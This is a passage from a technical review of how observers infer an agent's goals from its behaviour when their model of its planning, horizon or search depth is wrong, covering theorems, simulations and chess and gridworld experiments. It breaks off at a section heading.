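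A useful distance between reward functions ignores differences that don't affect how they rank policies, such as doubling every reward or some ways of moving reward from one step to another. Skalse and Abate therefore remove from each reward function the parts that don't affect the ranking, scale the remainder to length one, and take half the straight-line distance between the results. Reward functions at distance 0 rank all policies identically, and those at distance 1 rank them in reverse. A small distance guarantees that a policy optimised for one reward function does nearly as well as possible under the other.

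Skalse and Abate prove in their Theorem 4 that if the observer's discount factor differs at all from the agent's, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds for both optimal and Boltzmann agents, in any environment where actions make a difference. They describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, or close to unrelated, though by their formula 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees and a right angle is about 0.71. Even 60 degrees is a large error to get from a discount factor that is wrong in the fifth decimal place.

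Their explanation uses an environment with three states. From the start, the agent can go directly to the end or pass through a middle state on the way. With some invented numbers, two possible reward functions are:

| Reward function | Start to middle | Middle to end | Start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shifted | 90 | −98 | 1 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under the plain rewards and 90 − 0.9 × 98 = 1.8 under the shifted ones. The direct route is worth 1 in both cases, so the agent takes the detour under either reward function. At 0.91, the detour is worth 1.82 under the plain rewards but only 0.82 under the shifted ones, so the agent takes the detour under the plain rewards but the direct route under the shifted ones. With a larger shift, a smaller error in the discount factor is enough to change the route. This kind of shift is called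 potential shaping.

The figure of 0.5 comes from making the shift very large. Very large shifts in opposite directions give two reward functions that fit the same behaviour but rank policies in almost opposite orders, so the distance between them is close to 1. No single reward function the observer chooses can be much closer than 0.5 to both.

An error in the observer's model of how the environment responds to actions is just as damaging. An error in β does no harm by this measure, since it only rescales the inferred reward. But Skalse and Abate also show that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to arbitrary small changes in the policy. An agent that very slightly wants something behaves almost exactly like one that very slightly wants to avoid it. Requiring reward functions to have some minimum size doesn't help, because a reward function can meet the minimum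 through parts that don't affect behaviour.

### A more hopeful bound, and where it stops

Hong and colleagues also begin with a negative result. Their observer estimates the parameters θ of a reward function by finding the values that make the agent's actions most probable. They measure the error in the planner model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its probability under the model.

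Their instability theorem covers agents with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle. For any planner model, any set of observed actions and any tolerance, however small, they construct a true policy that stays within that tolerance of the model everywhere and makes the observed actions the most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the policy only at the observed actions. In their example, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1. For values of θ below 0.001, the true policy multiplies the probability density by a billion in a tiny window around the observed number. The window is so narrow that the overall divergence stays small. A chess engine with 30 legal moves has no continuous range of actions to contain such a window, so this construction doesn't carry over to it.

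Hong and colleagues regard such cases as unlikely in practice and exclude them by assuming strong log-concavity. This requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Informally, an action that becomes less likely as a reward grows can't become more likely again as the reward grows further. The expected squared error in θ is then at most 2/c times the average divergence D over the states the agent visits, so a better planner model lowers the maximum expected error in the inferred reward.

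One corollary deals with myopia, which they model as a difference between the observer's discount factor γ̃ and the agent's γ*:

D ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

|A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With four actions and a maximum reward of 1, discount factors of 0.5 and 0.6 give a bound of 4. That is already loose, because at a divergence of 4 the model typically gives the agent's actions about a fifty-fifth of their true probability. For 0.9 and 0.99, which are slightly closer together, the bound is 720. With these rewards the values of two actions can't differ by more than 200 at a discount factor of 0.99, which limits the divergence to about 201 in any case. The corollary therefore says nothing about this far-sighted pair, and the bound on the reward error still has to be multiplied by 2/c.

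The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In three small gridworlds, an agent could head for a distant goal past lava squares or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. The observer had to infer the goal's value, which was more than 1. Hong and colleagues made the agent increasingly short-sighted while the observer kept assuming the correct discount factor. The error in the inferred value rose less than proportionally with the divergence between the agent's policy and the observer's model of it, and small divergences didn't produce large errors. They found the same pattern in a spacecraft-landing game, where they trained a policy to imitate ten human players. The inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate as the observer's model came closer to that policy.

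In the myopia tests the agent was always less far-sighted than the observer assumed, so the tests don't cover an agent that looks further ahead. Log-concavity is also hard to reconcile with a limit on search. If a prize lies beyond the agent's search depth, changing the prize's value doesn't affect what the agent does, so the logarithm of each action's probability is a flat line and doesn't curve downwards. A planner with a hard cut-off breaks the assumption in every state from which its search can't reach the prize.

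### Why the two analyses disagree

The results are compatible because they concern different observers. In the experiments of Hong and colleagues, the observer infers a single number, such as the value of the goal. No value of that number corresponds to a reward of 90 followed by a penalty of 98. Their theory assumes that exactly one set of parameters fits the data best, and its bound is an average over the data the observer might see. The observer in Theorem 4 considers any reward function, and one bad case is enough for the model to fail.

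The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between parameters, but Skalse and Abate object that a reward function and its opposite can be arbitrarily close by this measure if both are small. They add that the best-fitting reward is rarely unique in real cases, and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds. These criticisms of the theorem are fair, but they don't explain away the experiments, where an observer with a sensible family of goals did quite well. The pessimistic result is the relevant one for an observer who knows almost nothing about what an agent might want.

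Neither analysis covers an error in search depth, which is not the same as an error in the discount factor, and the proof of Theorem 4 doesn't carry over to it directly. The proof relies on shifts in reward that leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, and a limited search can expose them. A one-step planner that gives every later position a score of zero would go directly to the end under the plain rewards in the table, where it compares 1 with 0. Under the shifted rewards it would go to the middle, where it compares 90 with 1. In general, potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a search of d steps, nearly all of these terms cancel and leave

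γ^d Φ(s_d) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state s₀ is the same for every plan, so only the term for the final state s_d can affect the choice. That term has the same effect as adding Φ to the evaluation function. An observer who knows the evaluation function can therefore detect the shift. Uncertainty about that function brings back the ambiguity that the search cut-off had removed, because the observer can't tell a shifted reward from a different way of scoring positions.

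### What more varied observations can recover

Even a perfect planner model leaves the reward open if the observer sees the agent in only one setting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a noisily rational agent whose noise level λ and discount factor are known. They show that the observer can choose any number v(s) for the long-run value of each state and still find exactly one reward function that fits the policy:

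f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ by taking action a in s. In a grid with 100 squares and four actions, the reward function has 400 numbers. The policy fixes only 300, which leaves one free number per square. Setting all the values v to zero makes the reward for each action proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the policy. The result is a noisy version of the greedy pair.

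Observing the agent in a second setting can remove this freedom. Cao and colleagues prove that if the observer sees policies for the same reward under two known discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, the reward is determined up to an added constant, which has no effect on behaviour. The agent's actions must have varied enough effects for the resulting equations to have a single solution. Two nearly equal discount factors can work in principle, but small errors in the estimated policies will then produce large errors in the reward. This approach suits software agents because an observer can run copies of the same agent in as many environments as needed, but it works only if the agent's goal stays the same in all of them.

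Cao and colleagues also consider tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, with a known reward for the final state. The agent's policy then depends on how many steps remain, and under certain conditions the policies for every number of remaining steps together determine the reward up to a constant. For example, this holds in a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every state within m moves, as long as the task lasts at least m + 1 steps.

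An agent with k steps left plans just like an agent that searches k steps ahead and uses the final reward as its evaluation function. The same result therefore applies to search depth if an observer can run an agent at every depth from one upwards, knows its evaluation function, and knows that it plans in the noisy way the theorem assumes. The result doesn't cover a conventional chess engine, which plans differently and has an opponent, but it suggests that running an agent at several depths can reveal what a single depth leaves ambiguous.

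Yao and colleagues study several experts who share a reward function but have different discount factors, which the observer doesn't know. Each additional expert adds more equations than unknowns, so wrong guesses about the discount factors become harder to reconcile with the behaviour. With three experts, the researchers searched a grid of possible discount factors in steps of 0.01, and in all three test domains only the true values allowed any reward function to fit. With two experts in the simplest domain, every pair of discount factors they tried allowed a perfect fit. About 40 per cent of the resulting reward functions then did badly on new tasks, so a perfect fit to two experts was no evidence that the observer had found their goal.

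### Predicting well with the wrong horizon

Xu and colleagues find that assuming too short a horizon can improve the learned policy. Their theorem bounds the gap between the expert's performance and the learned policy's by a sum of two terms. The first grows with the assumed discount factor, because a model with a longer horizon can fit many more policies and so overfits when data is scarce. The second shrinks as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one. The discount factor that best balances the two terms can therefore be lower than the true one, and in four sets of gridworld tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99, it always was.

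The bound is loose. For a true discount factor of 0.99 and an assumed one of 0.9, the second term alone is 90 times the maximum reward, while no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward. More importantly, the experiments counted the states in which the learned policy and the expert chose different actions, but didn't measure how close the learned reward was to the true one. An observer with little data on a far-sighted agent may predict its actions better by assuming a shorter horizon, but by Theorem 4, the observer could still be badly wrong about the agent's goals.

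Xu and colleagues also count how many policies are optimal for some reward function at each discount factor. The count is one at a discount factor of zero and never falls as the discount factor rises. With 100 states and four actions, it exceeds 10^49 when the discount factor is near one. The count of one requires all the candidate reward functions to agree on which action gives the highest immediate reward. Without that restriction, a greedy planner can produce any policy, as the greedy pair shows. Under the restriction, any policy that is optimal for some candidate at a low discount factor is also optimal for some candidate at a higher one. This helps explain why the agent's choices in the two-prize case never revealed the error of the observer who assumed too much foresight.

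### What a short list of goals changes

Inverse planning usually starts with a handful of candidate goals, which removes many of these difficulties because the list would not include a goal worth 90 at one step and −98 at the next. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of reward functions may avoid their negative results, provided the set still contains the true one. If the set contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ, and the model is ε-robust within the set, an observer who searches it will infer a reward within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ.

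Their definition is still an awkward fit for a short list, because it assumes that some candidate will match the agent's policy exactly. With a wrong planner model, usually none will. It is more useful to ask which goal the observer will favour after many decisions. Let π be the agent's real policy, and π₁ and π₂ the policies that the planner model predicts for two goals. On average, each decision changes the log odds of the first goal against the second by

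D(π‖π₂) − D(π‖π₁)

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states where the decisions occur. The observer ends up with the goal whose predicted behaviour is closest to the agent's. The planner model can be quite wrong, as long as its prediction for the true goal is closer than its prediction for any other goal on the list.

For example, suppose an agent goes left 90 per cent of the time at a fork. The observer's model gives a 60 per cent chance of going left for the true goal and 20 per cent for a rival. Both predictions are poor, but after ten visits to the fork the odds will typically favour the true goal by almost 10,000 to one. If the model instead underestimates the agent's depth and predicts 40 per cent for the true goal and 50 per cent for the rival, the odds after 50 visits will be about 9,000 to one in favour of the wrong goal. Similarly, the observer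 in the gem maze who assumes shallow search would become more certain with every repetition that the agent wants the key.

The choice of rival goals therefore matters as much as their number. Winning and losing at chess require such different play that an observer can usually tell them apart even with a crude model of the planner. Winning a game and winning a pawn are harder to tell apart, because the moves that distinguish them may be exactly those that a shallow model predicts wrongly. The list of goals is also a normative assumption. If the true goal is missing, the same calculation leads the observer to whichever listed goal predicts the most similar behaviour, and more data will only make the observer more confident in it.

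## Simulations in which the agent's true goal and depth are known

Simulation is the cleanest way to measure how often an observer with a poor model of the planner still infers the right goal. The experimenter writes the agent, gives it a goal and a search budget, and checks the observer's answer against them. Chan and colleagues point out that experiments on people offer no such check. Experimenters have to score a guess about what someone wants against their own estimate, which rests on assumptions about how that person plans. If those assumptions are wrong, the experimenters may never find out.

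Two models of planners with limited search have been tested in simulations where the agent's true goal and search depth are known. In the first, the agent draws a random search budget each time it plans. In the second, the observer infers the budget together with the reward.

### Planning a little, acting, and planning again

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues introduced the first model in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, as part of an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. Their simulated agent has a goal but doesn't have enough computation to plan all the way to it.

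The agent first draws a search budget, which is the largest number of states it will examine before acting. Two settings, q and r, control the draw. After each state the agent carries on with probability q, and it gives up the r-th time it fails to carry on. The average budget is

r · q / (1 − q)

Most of the tests used r = 2 and q = 0.95, which gives an average budget of 38 states. The most common budgets are 18 and 19, and about one plan in 28 gets a budget of 100 or more.

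The agent spends this budget on a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of the states it could examine next and always picks the one with the lowest estimated total cost:

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

Here c(s) is the cost of getting to state s, and h(s, g) is the heuristic's estimate of the distance from s to goal g. The noisy version picks s with probability proportional to exp(−f(s, g)/γ), where γ is a noise level, not a discount factor. At the usual setting of 0.1, a state that looks one step worse is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked, so the noise mainly breaks ties. At 0.5, the noisiest setting tested, such a state is about seven times less likely to be picked.

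When the budget runs out, the agent follows the path to the last state it picked, which is usually promising. It draws a new budget and searches again only when it reaches the end of that path or a state that wasn't in the plan.

Agents like this make recognisable mistakes. In one maze, the agent sets off for a blue gem, finds that it needs a second key, and turns back to fetch it. In another, it uses its only key on the first door it meets, because going through brings it closer to the blue gem, and can then never reach the gem. A limited search for the blue gem explains both paths. A noisily rational model explains them poorly because it gives the agent a fair chance of randomly undoing its earlier moves. When the agent turned back in the first maze, the model therefore still favoured a yellow gem that the agent had stopped pursuing.

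### Tracking goals and plans together

The observer sees only the agent's movements, and far too many plans could have produced them to list them all, so Sequential Inverse Plan Search samples possible plans with a particle filter. Each particle is a guess at both the agent's goal and the plan it has followed so far. The accuracy tests used ten particles per candidate goal.

At each time step, every particle predicts where the agent will be next. This needs no new planning if the particle's plan already covers that step. Otherwise, the program extends the plan by running the planner model from the current state. The program then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the observation given that prediction, allowing for small measurement errors. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the program copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones. Each goal's posterior probability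 is its share of the total weight.

Because the randomness is in the planning rather than in the individual moves, a few steps can be strong evidence of the goal. If only one goal's particles predicted a left turn, seeing that turn makes the goal almost certain. But the true goal can gain weight only if one of its ten sampled searches finds a route like the agent's. If finding a route requires examining 1,000 states in a single search, no particle will contain that plan, because with r = 2 and q = 0.95 the probability of a budget that large is about 3 in 10^21. Several short searches may still find the same route if the heuristic leads them in the right direction at each stage, which turns out to matter more than the size of the budget.

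### Limited search against full planning

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the algorithm in four domains. In Taxi, a cab takes a passenger to one of three places. Doors, Keys & Gems has mazes with three gems. In Block Words, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Intrusion Detection has 20 possible cyberattacks on up to ten servers. Some agents planned optimally, and the others used the limited-search model itself.

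The main baselines were two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Both try to compute the value of every action for every goal in advance, then treat the agent as noisily rational. One version updated its value estimates for randomly chosen states. The other, an artificial benchmark, was given the states the agents would visit and updated only those. The table shows the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first, three quarters of the way through the agent's path.

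| Domain | Goals | Possible states | Limited search | Inverse reinforcement learning | The same, with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | about 10^5 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Block Words | 5 | about 10^5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | about 10^30 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

In two of the larger domains, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did no better than a random guess, even after 250,000 updates. The limited-search observer visited about 2,100 states in the gem mazes and 13,300 in Intrusion Detection. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning beat the limited-search observer in Taxi, the only domain small enough for its calculation to finish properly, and the version with advance knowledge beat it in every domain. The advantage of limited search in these tests is that it takes little computation.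 It was no more accurate than full planning when full planning was feasible, even though many of the agents were limited-search planners themselves.

A third comparison, in the paper's supplement, supports this reading. It uses an older method, plan recognition as planning, which scores a goal by how far the agent has strayed from the best route to it:

P(path | g) ∝ exp(−β · extra steps)

The extra steps are the length of the path so far plus the shortest remaining path to g, minus the length of the best plan from the start. The observer must re-solve the whole planning problem for every goal at every step, which took up to 30 times as much computation as limited search. With optimal agents, this observer ranked the true goal first in every case in all four domains by the three-quarter mark. On the same paths, the limited-search observer ranked it first in 0.67, 0.80, 0.80 and 1.00 of cases.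 Some of that gap may come from using only ten particles per goal, but it gives a rough idea of how much accuracy an observer loses by assuming that a full planner is a limited one.

The older method, which uses full planning, did worse than the limited-search model when agents made irreversible mistakes. After an agent had wasted its key, no route to any of the three gems remained, so the older method gave them all equal probability, including one it had already ruled out. A deep planner should rarely make such mistakes, so the limited-search model's main strength is of little use for inferring a deep planner's goal.

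### Agents that search more than the observer assumes

The robustness tests come closest to the case of a deep agent and a shallow observer. The limited-search observer did about as well with fully optimal agents as with agents that matched its assumptions. The supplement also varies the agents' actual budgets and the observer's assumed budgets separately, which lets us compare an observer that underestimates an agent's budget with one that assumes the correct budget for the same agent. The budgets below are averages calculated from q and r.

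| Agent's average budget | Assumed average budget | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 38 | 8 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 76 | 76 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 76 | 38 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 76 | 19 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 38 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Underestimating how much the 38-state agents searched by almost fivefold didn't clearly change accuracy. Underestimating the 76-state agents lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points in the mazes and by between three and six in Block Words. These differences are small for the size of the test, because the accuracies move in steps of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 paths per condition, and 14 points is then about four paths. The supplement also reports accuracy in the matched condition in Block Words as 0.77, 0.80 or 0.87, depending on the table. The tests are therefore good evidence that accuracy doesn't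 collapse when the agent searches a few times more than the observer assumes, but they can't rule out a moderate loss.

Overestimating how much the agent searched reduced accuracy more than underestimating it. When the agents examined eight states on average and the observer assumed 38, accuracy in the mazes fell from 0.73 to 0.53. This fits the two-prize case, where the observer mistook a short search for a preference.

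The agent's evaluation function affected accuracy more than its budget did. In the gem mazes, the observer estimated distances by counting squares across and down, ignoring walls. Its accuracy was 0.73 for agents that shared this estimate and 0.90 for agents that used real walking distances. In Block Words, accuracy fell to 0.43 for agents with the crude goal-counting heuristic, but these agents behaved so erratically that even an observer that assumed the correct heuristic scored only 0.37.

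The reverse combination, in which the agents used the better heuristic and the *observer* used the crude one, is more informative about deep agents. The observer's accuracy was 0.33, compared with 0.77 for an observer with the right heuristic and 0.20 for a random guess among five words. The agents were competent and their goals could be inferred from their actions, but the crude heuristic didn't guide the observer's simulated searches towards sensible plans. A weak chess player watching a strong engine is in much the same position. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open whether observers need good models of an agent's heuristic to infer its goals, but their results suggest that observers often do.

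The encouraging results for optimal agents also depend on the setting. The observer chose among three gems or five words, all of them final goals, and it knew the exact effect of every action. In worlds this small, a chain of short searches will often come close to the optimal route. The tests therefore show that competence alone doesn't prevent an observer from inferring an agent's goal. They don't include moves like a sacrifice whose benefit comes far beyond the observer's search depth and which the observer's heuristic scores as a loss.

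### A horizon that is too short or too long

A different kind of experiment found more harm from underestimating. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, a robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been acting for some time. It never sees her move, so it infers what she wants by working out which reward functions would have led her to leave the room as it is. The robot has to assume a horizon, which in this model is both how far ahead Alice plans and how long she has been there.

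The robot performed worse at its tasks when the assumed horizon was too short. Almost any goal could explain one or two actions, so the robot learned little about what Alice wants. When the assumed horizon was too long, the robot still learned what to avoid, because a vase that stays intact while Alice walks around for a hundred steps is better evidence that she cares about it than one that stays intact for ten.

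The robot inferred Alice's goals less accurately when it assumed she had been acting for 100 steps. Her basket held two apples, and she could have picked many more in that time, so the robot concluded that she didn't care much about apples. In another room, where a toy train stops unless someone replaces its battery, the same assumption implied that Alice had waited until step 98 to replace it, which hardly any reward function would make sensible.

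The two sets of results differ because the limited-search observer sees the agent's whole path whatever budget it assumes, whereas the robot sees only one snapshot, and the horizon determines how much of Alice's behaviour came before it. Too short a horizon mostly left the robot uncertain, while too long a horizon could make it underestimate what Alice wanted. Neither error did much harm, because the robot combined its inferences with instructions it already had. At worst, it performed about as well as it would have by following those instructions alone.

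### Inferring the budget together with the reward

An observer who doesn't know the agent's budget can avoid choosing one. In the latent inference budget model of Jacob and colleagues, each agent i has its own probability distribution over budgets b, and the probability of an action is an average over that distribution:

P(a | s) = Σ_b P(b | agent i) · π(a | s, R, b)

Here π(a | s, R, b) is the probability that a planner with reward function R and budget b takes action a in state s. The program adjusts R and the budget distributions together to maximize the probability of the observed actions. The budget replaces the β of the noisily rational model. Unlike a low β, which makes an agent erratic everywhere, a low budget makes it fail only where the problem needs more search than the budget allows.

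Jacob and colleagues compute the sum over budgets without running the planner separately for each one. They use anytime algorithms, which can stop after any step and still return an answer. A search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19 on the way, and the observer can record which action the planner would have chosen at each depth. This takes 20 rounds of expansion, while separate searches to depths 1 to 20 would take 210 and give the same answers. The method can't represent an agent that searches deeper than the observer is able to.

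In the maze test, the five agents looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead and scored the positions at the edge of their search by a weighted average of the exit rewards, with nearer exits generally weighted more heavily. The noisily rational model predicted 20 per cent of moves, and inferring the budget raised this to 44 per cent. A random guess among four directions should be right 25 per cent of the time, so part of this gain comes from the noisily rational model doing worse than chance. Its fitted values of β were also about the same for all five agents, so they gave no information about how the agents differed.

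The program recovered the five budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues infer that the remaining errors come from the rewards, which means the agents' goals were harder to recover than their depths. Some of the errors may instead be unavoidable, because the agents chose their moves partly at random. The test was also easy, because the observer used the same formula that generated the agents' behaviour, including the form of the evaluation function. This removes the ambiguity between depth and evaluation, so the test shows that the calculation works but not that it would identify the depth of an unfamiliar agent.

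The second test used human chess games. Jacob and colleagues first trained a neural network on about six million human moves to suggest moves and evaluate positions. They modelled players as running a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time and concentrates on the lines that look best so far. On a set of about 75,000 moves, they fitted search budgets for players grouped by rating, by their opponent's rating, or by the time available.

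The network alone predicted 42.06 per cent of the moves. Adding a search with a fixed budget of 100 positions raised this to 43.64 per cent, and fitting the budget raised it to 44.17 per cent, a further gain of about half a percentage point. Another model, which kept the budget fixed and fitted how widely the search explored, reached 43.84 per cent at best. The fitted budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as one would expect if they measure how much a player calculates.

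The researchers assumed that everyone was trying to win, so this test doesn't involve inferring a goal. They also fixed the evaluation function before fitting any budgets, so the two could not trade off against each other. The test still shows that an observer can learn something about search depth from real moves when the goal and evaluation function are fixed in advance.

A third test did involve inferring intentions. In about 47,000 rounds of a game, a speaker described one of three colours and a listener tried to pick it out. The budget was the number of times the speaker reasoned through "what will they think I mean?" The program inferred deeper reasoning for better players, but it identified the intended colour 82.7 to 84.0 per cent of the time under every model, including one with no such reasoning. Modelling the speaker's depth correctly made little difference because, with only three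 colours, the words alone were nearly always enough to identify the right one.

### When looking further ahead hides the goal

The inference errors described so far come from a wrong model of the agent's planner. Chan and colleagues found that even when the observer's model is exactly right, a more far-sighted agent can reveal less about what it wants.

One of their examples is a grid with a large reward worth 4 beyond a hole in the ice and a small reward nearby worth either 1 or 0. A planner that sees the whole grid walks around the hole to the large reward in both cases, so an observer can't tell from its path whether the small reward is worth anything. A planner that looks five steps ahead stops at the small reward if it is worth 1 and walks on if it is worth 0. Stopping there is a mistake, because the large reward is worth more, but it lets the observer infer that the agent values the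 small reward.

The same effect appeared in a simulated driving task. A car had to merge into traffic, and it had one of four reward functions, each with a different weight on speed. Identifying which of the four equally likely rewards the car had takes ln 4, or 1.386 nats, of information. The table shows how much information the observer gained from watching drivers with different planning horizons. It also shows how closely a second inference method recovered the direction of the true reward, where 1 is a perfect match.

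| Driver's planning horizon | Information gained | Match with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

With a horizon of 3 or 5, drivers who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, and the others merged. An observer can gain at most ln 2, or 0.693, from this yes-or-no distinction, and gained close to that at a horizon of 3. With a horizon of 7, all the drivers merged in much the same way and the observer learned almost nothing. A car that pursued the reward inferred from the far-sighted drivers still drove reasonably well, with a normalised return of 0.86. So a badly wrong estimate of the goal can go unnoticed as long as the task stays the same.

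Noise can be informative for a similar reason. Suppose option A is worth 1 and option B is worth either 0 or 0.5. A perfect chooser always takes A. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 2 takes A 88 per cent of the time if B is worth 0 and 73 per cent if B is worth 0.5, so an observer who sees enough choices can work out B's value. Chan and colleagues prove that there are families of problems in which a Boltzmann agent's behaviour fully reveals its reward, while a perfectly rational agent's reveals nothing about it. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tested could make the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour did, if the irrationality was of the right strength and there was enough data.

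Deeper search therefore doesn't always make an agent's final goal easier to identify. It helps when the best long plans for different goals diverge, as they do for an engine whose goal is to win and one whose goal is to gain pawns, but it makes identification harder when those plans coincide and only a short-sighted agent would act differently depending on its goal. In that case, even an observer who can search as deeply as the agent can't tell the goals apart from its behaviour, because the agent would act the same way under either one.

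The benefit of known irrationality is also hard to obtain because, as Chan and colleagues accept, it requires a precise model of the agent's flaws. They suggest that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when showing a robot what they want. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to reduce its search budget, if the observer can control it, and watch where its choices change.

### Learning the planner from tasks with known goals

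An observer without a good model of the agent's planning may be able to learn one from the agent's behaviour on other tasks. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this using a neural network as the planner model. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. They trained it on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some agents were optimal, while others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident about risks, or prone to temptation.

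Their first method trained a network on 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. The researchers then froze the network and adjusted the rewards in 1,000 new examples until the network reproduced what the agent did. The second method used no known rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

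An inferred reward's score was the percentage of the greatest possible true reward that an optimal planner earned by pursuing the inferred one. Averaged over all the agents, the first method scored 90 per cent and the second 86. The same kind of network scored 80 per cent under the assumption that the agent was noisily rational and 67 under the assumption that it was optimal. Without the optimal starting point, the second method scored about 3 per cent, because it needed an assumption of rough competence to distinguish an agent that pursues a goal from one that pursues the opposite goal and always fails.

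The network's inaccuracy cancelled much of the benefit. For optimal agents, an exact planner model scored 98 per cent and the learned ones about 87. For short-sighted agents, learning didn't help. The first method scored 81 per cent and the second 83, the same as a network that assumed optimal planning. An exact optimal planner scored 87.5, even though it was the wrong model for these agents. An observer choosing between a precise but slightly wrong model and a flexible but imprecise one may do better with the precise model.

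Shah and colleagues had people in mind, but the first method suits AI agents in one respect, because a developer can give an agent thousands of tasks with known goals. The method depends on the agent planning the same way when nobody has set its goal. It also needs a network that can plan as far ahead as the agent. The network in their study ran ten rounds of planning, each of which passed information about rewards only to nearby squares. This was enough for a small grid, but to use the method on a deep planner, an observer would first have to train a comparably deep one.

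### The cost of simulating a deeper planner

Exact inference takes a lot of computation when there are many candidate goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* gives the number of search steps as G × B × T (goals times budget times actions). Its version of Block Words allows any English word that the blocks can spell as a goal, so there are between 145 and 807 candidates. With 807 words, a budget of 100 and 20 actions, exact inference takes about 1.6 million search steps.

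To handle a long list of possible goals, the study's program considers only a few likely ones. After each action, it proposes a few words that would complete the letters stacked so far, based on which letters tend to follow which. It then works out how an agent spelling each word would have acted and drops the words that don't fit the observed actions. For example, a stack reading "ink" suggests "pink". If the agent then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the agent would have to move the T again before using the P. With two guesses after each action, the program needs at most about 46,000 search steps for the 20 actions, mostly to check new guesses against earlier actions.

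When the program proposed words from any stack on the table, the guesses alone gave the true word an average probability of 0.07. Using inverse planning to check these guesses against the agent's actions raised this to 0.12 with two samples and 0.16 with 50. With a better rule for guessing, the figure was 0.18 with ten samples, and the study reports accuracy similar to that of exact inference. Inference with two samples also matched people's answers more closely than exact inference did.

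Proposals reduce the number of goals the observer has to test (G), but not the amount of planning needed to test each one (B). If the agent examines 10,000 positions per decision, the observer has to examine about as many to test a single guess properly. The proposals also rely on familiar combinations of subgoals. For example, a partial word suggests its endings because the observer knows English. The study includes "garden path" cases, in which the first few letters suggest a plausible word but turn out to be steps towards another. A deep planner whose early moves serve an unfamiliar purpose could produce such cases regularly, and the true goal might then never be proposed.

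Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, use a far richer source of guesses about the goal. A robot watches someone do a task between one and three times, for instance putting utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, proposes explanations in the form of short Python programs that specify goals, their order and any constraints. A planner then scores each program by how rational the demonstration would have been if that were the intention, and the model uses the scores to suggest better programs. In new scenes, the robot's success rate was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three, than that of similar systems that didn't score explanations this way. The method greatly reduces the need for a fixed list of goals, but it assumes that the demonstrator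 is a nearly optimal planner whose actions the robot's own planner can reproduce.

Other recent work makes similar assumptions. *AutoToM* (2025) automatically builds the observer's model of an agent. When the model explains the behaviour poorly, AutoToM changes which beliefs, goals and other mental states the model includes, but it still assumes that the agent acts rationally given those states. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a particle filter derived from Sequential Inverse Plan Search to model people who watch other characters search for treasure. The characters are near-optimal planners who differ in what they want and what they know about the map, but not in how far ahead they look.

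No simulation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to include agents that deliberately search further than the observer's model assumes. The 2020 supplement is still the closest, but the largest measurable gap in its tests is a factor of about five, compared with roughly a hundred between a human grandmaster's search budget and AlphaZero's.

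## How human observers read an agent's goals

Experiments on human observers mostly score a model against people's judgements, whereas the simulations score it against the agent's true goal. Participants watch an agent and say what they think it wants, and the model scores well if its goal posterior resembles their answers. A good score shows what people assume about how others plan, not whether they identify the goal correctly. Those assumptions matter for AI agents because people will often be watching them.

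### Judging goals in a maze

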